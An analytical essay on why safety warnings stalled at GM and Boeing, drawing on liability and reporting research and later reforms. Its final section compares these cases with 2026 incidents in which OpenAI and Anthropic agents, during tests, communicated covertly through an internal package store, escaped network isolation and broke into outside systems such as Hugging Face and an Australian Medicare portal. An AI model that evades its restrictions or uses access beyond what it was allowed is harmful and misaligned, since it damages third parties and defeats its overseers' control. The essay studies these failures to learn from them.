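Divided responsibility explains more of the later delay. Several executives took turns overseeing infrequent meetings about the switch, and none made sure it entered the recall process. Divided responsibility should also have slowed GM in 2005, but that summer Product Investigations promptly took the stalls to the first recall meeting. In 2012, the same group knew the fault could disable airbags, but it kept the matter out of that meeting for more than a year. The staff became less willing to use the formal process as the fault became more serious. This is the best evidence that they feared the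 consequences of a formal decision, including NHTSA's questions. They also feared harm to the business, and the two motives are hard to separate.

Publicity worked faster than any of the legal threats. GM left the Ion and several other models out of its first recall on February 7, 2014. After intense criticism in the press, the vice presidents met again on February 24 and added them. GM announced the decision the next day, and NHTSA did not open its investigation into the late notice until February 26. GM had already accepted that the switch was dangerous before it added these models, so this was a much easier decision than ordering the first recall.

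By a rough count, the law may explain seven of the 20 months between the spring of 2012 and GM's recall. The Melton lawsuit accounts for about four months in 2013, and the postponed decision at the end of that year accounts for about three more. If GM's wish to have every answer ready for NHTSA also counts as a legal cause, the law could have contributed to all 20 months, but the recall came almost twelve years after DeGiorgio approved the switch. Without the lawsuits, GM would probably have taken even longer.

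## What does research elsewhere show about liability and internal reporting?

Investigators examined GM and Boeing because people died after warnings failed. If fear of a lawsuit leads another manufacturer to fix a part in time, there is no crash to investigate. These two cases therefore can't show how often legal exposure discourages warnings and how often it prompts them. Research on corporate penalties, juries, pilots, hospitals and employees fills part of that gap, although little of it measures whether more warnings reach someone who can act on them.

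### When looking for trouble raises the expected fine

The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that the threat of a larger fine does not necessarily make a company look harder for violations. She and Kraakman restated the argument in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997).

An American company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even if they disobey its instructions. Monitoring employees lowers the fine the company can expect, because employees who think the company will catch them break the law less often. But monitoring also produces records of the violations that still occur, and prosecutors can subpoena those records. If the records raise the expected fine by more than deterrence lowers it, a company that wants to minimize its costs will choose not to monitor.

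Suppose the fine is 100, the chance of a violation is 10 percent, and the authorities punish one violation in five. The expected fine is 0.10 × 0.20 × 100, or 2. An audit cuts the chance of a violation to 8 percent, but the evidence it creates raises the chance of punishment to 50 percent. The expected fine is now 0.08 × 0.50 × 100, or 4. The audit prevents a fifth of the violations but doubles the company's expected fine, and the company also has to pay for the audit.

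A larger fine makes this worse. With a fine of 1,000, the company can expect to pay 20 without the audit and 40 with it, so the audit adds 20 to its expected costs instead of 2. The audit would lower the expected fine only if it brought the chance of a violation below 4 percent.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish such "policing" from prevention, which makes violations rarer without making them easier to detect. Ordinary liability works well for prevention. Their reasoning implies that liability encourages a carmaker to fit a stronger switch but may discourage it from searching its claims files to find out whether the old switch is dangerous.

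The model shows that this effect is possible, but not how common it is. That depends on how much a particular audit deters and how much evidence it adds, which outsiders rarely know. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about intentional wrongdoing, though they thought their conclusions also applied to some accidental harm. They also assumed that companies weigh expected penalties, which nobody at GM appears to have done. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Battle for our Souls*, later allowed for the psychological evidence that people make most decisions intuitively and that the law can also deter by expressing condemnation.

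### How a lower penalty can reward the search

Arlen and Kraakman proposed making the penalty depend on what the company did about violations. In the simplest version, a company that monitors properly and reports what it finds pays nothing. The audit in the example then lowers the expected fine from 2 to 0, so it is worth doing if it costs less than 2.

The drawback is that the company no longer pays for the harm its monitoring fails to prevent, so it has less reason to buy better parts or to stop selling a dangerous product. Arlen and Kraakman therefore preferred a high penalty with a discount for companies that monitor and report. The discounted fine should equal the harm from a violation divided by the chance of detecting it. If a violation in the example causes harm of 50 and the chance of detection after an audit is 50 percent, the discounted fine is 100. The full fine has to be much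 higher, say 400.

| Rule | Expected fine without an audit | Expected fine with an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 100 for every company | 2 | 4 |
| Fine of 100, but nothing for companies that audit and report | 2 | 0 |
| Fine of 400, but 100 for companies that audit and report | 8 | 4 |

Under the last rule, the audit saves the company 4, and the company's remaining expected fine equals the harm it is expected to cause (8 percent of 50, or 4).

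American law already had discounts of this kind. Federal sentencing guidelines introduced in 1991 reduce the fine for a company that has met certain compliance duties, and by the end of 1996 at least 18 states gave some legal protection to companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman thought both schemes gave companies too little reason to monitor, investigate and report. Their own proposal requires a court or regulator to judge whether the monitoring was good enough. It is fairly easy to judge whether a brokerage recorded its phone calls, but much harder to judge whether engineers thought carefully enough about a stalling car.

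By the summer of 2012, reporting the defect could no longer reduce GM's fine. A discount for a late but voluntary report might have given the staff a reason to stop waiting, if they were thinking about the fine at all. Arlen does not favor leniency in general, and she told Corporate Crime Reporter (*Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*) that criminal prosecution of companies was still necessary.

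### Mock jurors and the written analysis

The companies Arlen describes worry about evidence of a violation. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, studied whether a company can also suffer for having analyzed a risk, with real verdicts in mind. In a 1973 analysis for GM, the engineer Edward Ivey valued each death in a fuel fire at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. His memo was central to a 1999 trial in Los Angeles over a crash that had severely burned six people in a Chevrolet Malibu. Their lawyers said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages.

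Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, described two experiments with people eligible for jury service, 489 in the first and 206 in the second. Participants read about a carmaker that had decided against a safer electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded compensation of $800,000. Different groups read different accounts of how the company reached its decision, then said whether they would add punitive damages and, if so, how much.

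| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it believed the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, NHTSA's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
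| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The median award was ten times higher against a company that had used the regulator's value of life than against one that had done no analysis. Viscusi suggested that the $3 million figure served as an anchor, a number participants felt they had to exceed. In an abstract of his first study, *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he said that analysis also made punitive awards more frequent, but in his 2015 account only the amounts rose.

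These experiments are good evidence about cause because they changed the description of the company's reasoning while keeping the cost and expected deaths the same. They are weaker evidence about real trials. MacCoun pointed out in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that such research often tests individuals, whereas juries deliberate, and that simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in court.

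MacCoun also disputed Viscusi's claim that the results were due to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. All the participants knew the outcome, so that bias can't easily explain why their awards differed. MacCoun thought they might object to trading lives for money. If he is right, better instructions to jurors may not help much. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, did find that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards.

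Viscusi argued that GM neglected safety probably because of how courts had treated safety analyses. He noted that the Valukas report mentions no safety study of the switch. GM's list of words to avoid fits his argument, but his experiments measured the reactions of jurors, not engineers. A simpler explanation for the missing study is that GM's engineers had classified the stalls as a convenience issue and saw no safety risk to analyze.

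His remedy resembles Arlen and Kraakman's discount. People suing a company could not use its risk analysis as evidence if the company had followed the government's methods and used the government's value of life, which was $9.1 million at the time. The company would lose this protection if it refused to adopt a safety measure that its analysis favored. By that standard, spending the $37.7 million that GM estimated for new switches would have been justified if they prevented five deaths. GM's slides from December 2013 listed six deaths, so an honest analysis might well have supported a recall.

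### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation has long offered people who report their mistakes some protection from punishment. AOPA, a pilots' association, says the FAA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System after investigators of a 1974 airline crash found that people in the industry were not sharing information. The FAA and NASA agreed on the system in 1976, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports to NASA, which, unlike the FAA, does not enforce the flying rules. The FAA's current guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), also invites reports from "any other person."

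A pilot who reports an incident can have the penalty waived if the FAA later finds a violation. According to NASA (2021), the pilot must file within 10 days, must have had no violation in an FAA enforcement case in the previous five years, and must not have shown a lack of qualification or competence in the incident. The waiver also generally excludes crimes, intentional violations and accidents, according to the training site CFI Notebook (*Aviation Safety Reporting Program*).

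The FAA can therefore still punish the most serious misconduct, and pilots have a reason to report close calls before they lead to an accident. The deadline is also stricter than the one GM faced, because a pilot can't extend it by putting off a decision. A pilot's 10 days begin with the violation, or when the pilot knew or should have known about it, while a carmaker's five days begin when it decides that a defect affects safety.

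AOPA says pilots often file reports to get the waiver, which suggests that protection from punishment brings in information. But this doesn't show how many reports the FAA would lose without the waiver. The system also offers confidentiality and an independent recipient, so the number of reports can't show which feature matters most. Eisenbraun asks in a subtitle whether immunity is "the vital provision". One could compare pilots who qualify for the waiver with those whose recent violations rule it out, but the two groups may differ in other ways that affect how often they report.

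The waiver would have done little for the Boeing employees who questioned MCAS, because doubting a design breaks no flying rule and so carries no FAA penalty. Being able to report confidentially to someone outside Boeing might have helped them more.

### Hospitals that admit errors

Some American hospitals tell patients about mistakes even though the disclosure may give a patient the basis for a lawsuit. Through communication and resolution programs, they investigate the injury, explain it to the patient, apologize, and offer compensation where appropriate. In an abstract in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, Timothy McDonald traced the idea to a 1999 article by Kraman and Hamm, and said that hospitals in California, Illinois and Michigan had since reduced their liability with such programs.

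The measured effects on claims are mostly favorable. The literature review *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* covers five studies of these programs and of laws that keep doctors' apologies out of court. Three found fewer claims, lower costs and faster handling. A fourth found no clear improvement in those outcomes, and the fifth found fewer complaints and more satisfied patients.

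Ho and Liu studied the apology laws on a larger scale, using national records of malpractice payments. According to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, payments were $32,342, or 13 percent, lower in states with such a law than in other states. Comparing states helps rule out nationwide trends as the cause, but states that pass apology laws may differ from the others in ways that also affect payments. The average could also be lower because more patients with minor injuries received payments.

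Comparing one hospital before and after it adopts a program is less reliable, because other things change at the same time. For example, in 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began requiring them to disclose unexpected outcomes, according to *The power and pain of words*. Similarly, the obstetrics review reports that in Britain, obstetrics and gynecology fell from 28 to 16 percent of negligence claims in the decade after 1995–96, while maternity services were adopting new risk management standards. But there was no evidence that the standards had directly affected the claims.

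Even a convincing fall in claims would not show that staff report more errors to their managers. The review of the five studies lists no results on staff confidence or workplace culture, and none of the research it covers measured patient deaths or illness. The studies do weaken one argument for secrecy, since honesty with injured patients does not seem to have led to many more lawsuits.

Supporters believe the programs also improve safety. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, argue that investigators who don't have to wait for a lawsuit are more likely to uncover dangers, including problems with staff conduct. The delay the Melton lawsuit caused at GM makes the argument plausible, but Boothman runs a consulting firm and the article's abstract gives no measurements. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to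 harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, are more cautious, writing that after 25 years hospitals still find it hard to disclose errors reliably, partly because people tend to minimize a mistake and hope it will pass without consequences.

### Why employees keep quiet

Changing a company's penalties does not necessarily change what its employees fear. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26 percent of respondents said they had withheld information about problems or ideas because speaking up seemed useless, while 20 percent said they had done so because they feared personal consequences. At one multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common a reason as fear for not sharing ideas with a supervisor. Both findings come from an article co-written by the management researcher Ethan Burris and quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up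 at Work?* (2015).

When researchers describe fear of personal consequences in more detail, they usually mean fear of damage to a career. BI Norwegian Business School (2021), reporting on a study of 33 countries, lists fear of personal consequences as one of four broad reasons for silence and mentions people who worry that their superiors will label them troublemakers. Steven Oakley was reluctant to push safety issues at GM because of the same kind of worry.

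These figures can't show how often legal fear keeps employees quiet, because none of them separates the fear of being sued or prosecuted from the fear of losing a job or a promotion. They also cover both safety warnings and ordinary suggestions, and employees who withhold ordinary suggestions probably aren't worried about prosecution. Researchers could settle part of the question by surveying employees only about safety problems and asking separately about fear of legal action, fear for their careers, and the belief that speaking up is futile.

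People may also misjudge or misreport their own reasons, and "nobody would have listened" is easier to admit than "I was afraid". But if employees see reporting as futile as often as the surveys suggest, many will stay silent even when the law protects those who report. They would need to see that earlier warnings had led to a decision. Arlen and Kraakman's scheme might help indirectly, because a company that would lose its discount for ignoring a problem has a reason to follow up, and employees have a reason to believe it will.

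Exhaustion may matter as well. Lainidi, Johnson, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, combined 84 studies covering 34,975 people and concluded that burnout was more closely associated with silence than with how much people spoke up, though most of the evidence concerned emotional exhaustion. Dalhousie University's *Silence speaks volumes* (2024) also links depression and anxiety to silence, because both feed the fear of repercussions and the belief that speaking up won't help. We can't tell from an association whether burnout makes people quiet or keeping quiet about problems wears them out. Either way, a factory with overworked staff, like the one Ed Pierson described, would be a bad place to rely on people volunteering their concerns.

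## Did warnings reach the top more reliably after the reforms?

Warnings probably reached the top more reliably at GM after the reforms, although the public evidence is mostly promises and a burst of recalls. Boeing gave its employees new ways to report danger, and some of their warnings reached senior leaders. The company was still working on one set of those warnings in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight.

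Both companies changed many things at once, so the reforms are only a rough test of why the earlier warnings stalled. If employees mainly lacked a safe way to speak up, a new reporting channel should have helped a great deal. If the main problem was that nobody had to decide what to do about warnings, the channel would have brought in more of them without getting them resolved.

### GM's new people and procedures

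GM announced its main changes in June 2014, when it released the Valukas report. It dismissed 15 employees and disciplined five others, DBusiness reported. The dismissals punished individuals for inaction, which a fine on the company could not do. They may also have taught employees to avoid any problem that could end badly.

GM put Jeff Boyer in charge of its safety processes as vice president of global vehicle safety. It also added 35 product safety investigators and moved recall decisions to "the highest levels of the company". The extra investigators addressed a weakness, since GM had left the airbag failures to a single engineer for years. Moving the decisions higher was less clearly an improvement, because three vice presidents already had the final say on recalls and the switch case took almost twelve years to reach them.

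The Speak Up for Safety program encouraged employees to report possible dangers "quickly and forcefully". This might have helped someone like Steven Oakley, who was afraid to press safety issues, but it would have done little for the engineers of 2005, who thought the stalls were a nuisance and saw no danger to report.

GM's board also promised a stand-alone risk committee, less than two years after it had abolished the previous one. Millikin, the general counsel, told the Senate subcommittee that he now wanted to see any case involving a death or serious injury before his lawyers settled it or took it to trial. The old rule had depended on the size of the settlement.

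### What the consent order required

GM's consent order with NHTSA went further than the company's announcements because it banned specific practices. Paragraph 24 forbids GM to delay a meeting about a possible recall on the grounds that it has not yet found the precise cause, a remedy or a repair plan. Staff had given such reasons for keeping the switch out of the recall process in 2012 and 2013.

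Paragraph 24 sets no deadline for the meeting. A manager could still put it off because the agenda was full, or never propose it. GM must tell the people who decide on recalls about safety concerns "in a reasonably expeditious manner", but that wording is vague.

Under paragraph 26, GM had to send NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue that its investigators or its safety organization were considering in cars already on the road. If the rule had existed in 2011, NHTSA would have learned about two and a half years before the recall that GM was investigating the Cobalt's airbags. The rule might not have worked in 2005, when Product Investigations opened and closed its inquiry into the stalls within five days. It also covered only issues that GM considered safety-related, and it expired after a year.

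A companion rule partly closed that gap. For at least a year, GM had to meet with NHTSA every month to discuss safety issues as well as new service bulletins and its decisions on frequent warranty claims. The Cobalt's stalls could have come up at such a meeting even when labeled a "customer convenience" issue.

Paragraph 19 of the order required GM to keep strengthening its process for reporting safety concerns and to "rigorously enforce" its ban on retaliation. GM had three months to describe both to NHTSA in writing. The order does not specify who should investigate retaliation complaints or what should happen to a manager who punishes an employee for speaking up. Like paragraph 24 and the training commitment in paragraph 20, this commitment has no end date.

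GM also had to cut the number of steps before a recall decision and meet with NHTSA within 120 days to test the new process on hypothetical defects. The test was sensible because the old procedure had also looked quick on paper.

### The recalls of 2014

By July 2014 GM had announced a record number of recalls. "I see it as a good sign," Senator Claire McCaskill said at the hearing of her Senate Commerce subcommittee. She was probably right that GM had become more willing to recall cars, but this doesn't prove that new warnings were reaching the top faster.

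Some of the recalls dealt with old warnings. GM recalled the Impala in June 2014, more than eight years after an employee had written that its switch was "a serious safety problem". A company that searches its files after a scandal will find many such cases at once, even if it handles new warnings no better than before. Prosecutors and Congress were investigating GM that summer, which gave it a strong reason to recall a car when in doubt. A rise in recalls can also mean that a company has built more defective cars.

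A better measure would be the time between the first internal report of a danger and the decision on a recall. GM gave NHTSA rough averages of this kind in 2013 but does not seem to have published any since. The main evidence that warnings moved up faster at GM is therefore the new rules and the company's compliance with them.

### Boeing's changes after the crashes

In 2019 a temporary committee of Boeing's directors spent about five months reviewing how the company designed aircraft. The board then set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, filling the gap that shareholders later complained about in court. The board also changed who received warnings. All engineers would now report through their managers to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive and would review all safety reports. This addressed the problem Michael Teal had described, of being responsible for the work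 of engineers he did not supervise.

In the same year, Boeing opened an internal website called Speak Up, where employees could report safety concerns confidentially. In 2021 it separated the management of its authorized representatives from the engineers whose designs they checked. A year later it gave the representatives an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser they could consult about problems at work.

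Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. Section 102 required the FAA to make manufacturers such as Boeing adopt a safety management system, a formal routine for finding hazards, assessing the risk and checking that the remedies work. Each manufacturer would also need a code of ethics stating that safety was its highest priority. Section 103 required an outside review of manufacturers that do certification work for the FAA.

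In 2009, Boeing told the FAA that it expected the benefits of a safety management system for its own organization to be "small". In 2015, three years before the first crash, it promised to adopt one as part of a settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses. The system began operating in June 2021. In April 2024, the FAA issued the rule that Congress wanted and gave Boeing 36 months to comply.

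### What the expert panel heard

The review required by section 103 is the most detailed study of whether Boeing's employees felt able to speak up. The panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analyzed seven surveys by the company and its unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour with Boeing and FAA employees, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

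Employees told the panel that they preferred to take concerns to their managers and doubted that Speak Up was anonymous. Preferring managers can be a good sign, since employees who trust their manager have less need of a separate reporting system. But the panel could not confirm that Boeing recorded these informal reports or resolved them systematically. Employees who did use the formal channels often never learned what happened to their reports.

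Boeing allowed managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline to also investigate safety reports, possibly including reports about the managers' own part of the company. This made some employees hesitate to report concerns. Others said they had missed an expected raise after voicing concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibited retaliation.

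The panel said Boeing's reorganization of the authorized representatives had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide who would be furloughed. Some representatives who checked engineering work had hardly met their new official supervisors and still reported to their old ones. The panel also heard of cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the representatives and the FAA's own oversight staff, without consulting either.

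Boeing gave the panel no data on whether its measures for the representatives were working. The product safety score made up about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus for 2022, which suggests that safety had a modest weight in their pay.

The panel relied mainly on qualitative evidence and did not say what share of employees feared retaliation, so its results cannot be compared with the 29 percent of representatives who were worried about reporting pressure in 2016. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which could have made them more guarded. Still, with so many interviews at six Boeing sites, a few disgruntled employees are unlikely to explain the pattern. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

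### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a few weeks before the panel finished, a door plug tore away from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers at the Renton factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier could replace five damaged rivets. Boeing's instructions required workers to record the removal, which would have led to an inspection afterwards, but nobody recorded it. Someone closed the plug the next day, when none of the specialists who normally did this work were on duty, and nobody inspected it.

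Employees had been warning Boeing about the instructions for years. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) counts 35 Speak Up reports about the removal procedure between January 2019 and April 2024. The reports covered all of Boeing's production lines, and some may have come in after the accident. The instructions were more than 50 pages long and listed more situations where a record was unnecessary than where one was required. Boeing had substantively revised them 11 times in ten years, and managers had often responded to mistakes by adding text.

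Boeing's reporting system partly worked, since employees had described a faulty procedure and senior leaders had heard about it. The main failure was that leaders left the procedure in use while they studied it. Boeing began a formal review of the risks of removals in June 2023, three months before the workers opened the plug, and had not finished it when the plug blew out in January 2024.

The rivets received attention much more quickly. Boeing's staff tracked the repair in an internal log, which they used to ask for help with delayed work. On September 14 they raised it from first-line supervisors to second-level managers, and three days later to the director's level. An entry that day correctly warned that if the plug had to come out, someone would need to write a removal record first. The next morning the staff moved the issue back down a level because a mechanic was opening the plug.

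The rivets were delaying interior work on an aircraft moving along the production line, so every manager had a reason to respond within days, whereas the faulty instructions weren't delaying anything. Similarly, before certification, a threat to Boeing's training promise went straight to the program's leaders, while the ten-second test stayed in technical documents. In both cases the difference may have had more to do with urgency than with fear.

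Most of the Boeing production workers the NTSB interviewed were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, but a few thought that reporting would be useless or would count against them. Investigators asked 15 of the workers what a safety management system was, and none could explain it. The board planned a wider survey of Boeing's workforce for October 2024 but abandoned it because of a seven-week strike, and concluded that it could not assess the company's safety culture. It asked the FAA to appoint an independent panel to do so.

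The NTSB also blamed the FAA. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said in the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that Boeing and the FAA should both have noticed the problems that caused the accident. The removal procedure had come up in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023, some of which Boeing reported itself. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrections each time, and its records system did not help inspectors see that the problem kept returning.

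### The proposed fine and the position in late 2026

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of the hundreds of violations concerned quality control at Renton and at a supplier's factory in Kansas. In one case, an authorized representative decided that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and another Boeing employee pressed the representative to approve it anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

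This is a single case, but it is close to what the 2021 reorganization was meant to prevent. The FAA did not say whether the representative gave in or how the agency found out. The proposed fine was the legal maximum, but it was less than a tenth of what GM had paid in 2014. According to Airways, Boeing said it was reviewing the penalties and working on its safety culture.

The evidence from the panel, the accident and the fine covers Boeing only up to early 2024, so it shows little about later changes. After the accident, the company held group meetings where production workers could raise concerns. It also chose six warning signs to watch, such as hours of rework per aircraft, each with set limits that trigger corrective action. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted the FAA as saying it had "fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing".

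As of late 2026, the main legal reform is incomplete. Boeing has until May 2027 to comply with the rule on safety management systems, more than six years after Congress asked for it and more than eleven after the company first promised to adopt one. The FAA's own target dates for better oversight run to March 2028. The criminal case against Boeing ended in 2026 without a conviction, so prosecutors can no longer use that charge to pressure the company while it finishes the work.

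### Duties and invitations

Some of the reforms required a specific person or committee to act, and a few of those also specified when. Others only told employees that they were free to speak up.

| Reform | What it changed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| GM: paragraph 24 | Recall committees may not wait for a cause, a remedy or a repair plan | No date for the meeting |
| GM: paragraph 26 | NHTSA sees every safety issue under investigation | Monthly, for one year |
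| GM: settlement review | The general counsel sees cases of death and serious injury | Before settlement or trial |
| GM: Speak Up for Safety | Employees hear that they should report dangers | None announced |
| Boeing: engineers' reporting line | The chief engineer receives safety reports | None announced |
| Boeing: Speak Up website | Employees can report confidentially | None announced |
| FAA rule of 2024 | Boeing must run a safety management system | May 2027 |

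Employees used Boeing's website to describe the faulty removal procedure, and without their reports the company might have started its review even later. But a report on the website did not oblige anyone to correct the procedure, or suspend the work it covered, by a set date.

The GM rules come closer to such an obligation, although paragraph 24 only removes three excuses for delay. NHTSA could also compare GM's monthly lists to see which issues had not progressed. Boeing's reports stayed mostly within the company, and FAA inspectors had not been trained to check Boeing's voluntary safety management system.

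The expert panel recommended that Boeing record and resolve every safety concern an employee raises with a manager, tell the employee the outcome, and assign investigations to people independent enough for employees to trust. These steps would make warnings much harder to lose, but the panel set no deadline for resolving them. Boeing had recorded the complaints about removals, but its leaders were still reviewing the procedure when the door plug came off.

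## What can AI developers take from the two cases?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers during internal tests. At OpenAI, as at Boeing before the door plug came off, staff had noticed a problem but work had continued. The older cases' lessons about who decides, and by when, apply well to these companies, but the lessons about recognizing a defect apply less well because nobody has written a specification for AI models comparable to the torque specification for GM's ignition switch.

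### How far the comparison holds

OpenAI ran its models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. It had cut many of them off from the internet and from each other. In May 2026, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and used a flaw in it to get online. An internal team saw an agent doing both in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

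A second warning came a month later, on June 27, when a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skills in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents then overloaded Artifactory, which failed on July 4. The security team repaired it, and the tests resumed on July 7. Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

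Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. Both descriptions fit the July outage. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders who handled the outage either did not know about it or did not understand what it meant. Similarly, Michael Teal approved a more powerful MCAS at Boeing without hearing about the ten-second test.

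Like the ignition switch defect, the hazard also involved more than one team's work. The security team removed exposed passwords, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the service, which were sensible responses to a security problem. Explaining why the agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions was a job for alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behavior does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". GM's engineers had made a similar split when they considered the stall separately from the airbags.

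AI developers run many of their own safety tests and decide for themselves whether to pause because of the results. Boeing's authorized representatives at least owed a formal duty to the FAA. Anthropic used an outside firm, Irregular, for some of its hacking tests, but neither company noticed that the test machines had a live internet connection.

The AI companies' accounts contain less evidence of commercial pressure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false positives. This resembles Ed Pierson's account of Boeing's Renton factory, but Boeing refused Pierson's request for a pause, while Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in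 April and flagged more than 10 percent of them for repair. Neither AI company's account describes anyone overruling a safety warning to protect a release date, though a company has little reason to disclose that.

An AI developer can stop its product much faster than a carmaker can. GM's staff could say in 2012 that they had no parts ready, but an AI developer usually can't give that reason for a delay. On July 19, OpenAI's responders began shutting down the hacking test about five and a half hours after the alert that finally led them to the intrusion. Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI halted the last training and use of the main model on July 25 and found another version from the same family still running on July 29. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall them.

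Defects are harder to define in an AI model than in an ignition switch. A GM engineer could settle an argument about the switch with a torque gauge. In a hacking test, the model is supposed to break into a computer, so whether it succeeded or committed a real intrusion depends on whose computer it broke into. Anthropic's diagnosis of its incidents changed within weeks. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models, but in September it wrote that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

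AI developers also have no century of crash data to draw on. Two of the organizations that Claude models broke into had not noticed until Anthropic told them, so a developer cannot count on complaints to reveal a pattern. Unlike GM, though, a developer has a nearly complete record of what its product did. The volume of that record makes it hard to search. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth intrusion. It eventually searched about 481 million transcripts.

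Employees of AI companies also leave records, because they do much of their work in chat channels and shared documents that can be searched years later. Those records help colleagues check whether anyone has seen a fault before, but they help plaintiffs' lawyers just as much. The GM habit of taking no notes would be hard to keep up in such a company, so its lawyers may have more reason than GM's did to worry about how employees word things.

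### The 84 days before Australia heard

On June 18, an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. It found a way to run commands on Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The company told the Australian government about the incident on September 10.

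Those 84 days include two failures. OpenAI took up to 55 days to detect the intrusion, then at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. Its security team had recorded the intrusion internally by August 12, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

As far as the record shows, the intrusion went unreported during the first period because nobody had looked for it, not because anyone concealed it. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident led the company to review earlier runs. A reporting deadline would not have shortened this delay, but routine monitoring might have.

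There may have been an earlier chance to start looking. Agents had also been posting on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses tied to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers took this as a sign that employees had noticed and shut the agents down. The researchers inferred this from web traffic, which doesn't show who at the company knew. If they are right, staff stopped the activity on one site and nobody asked where else the agents had been.

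The second period looks much more like the GM case. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before it sent the agencies a full report, and has since conceded that it should have shared its early results. GM's staff also held back the ignition switch problem until they had every answer ready. In both cases, people may have sincerely believed that a complete report was more responsible than a partial one.

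The notice was still inaccurate after the wait. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys), but later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. Meanwhile, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took it offline on September 15, five days after the email and 34 days after OpenAI's internal record. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

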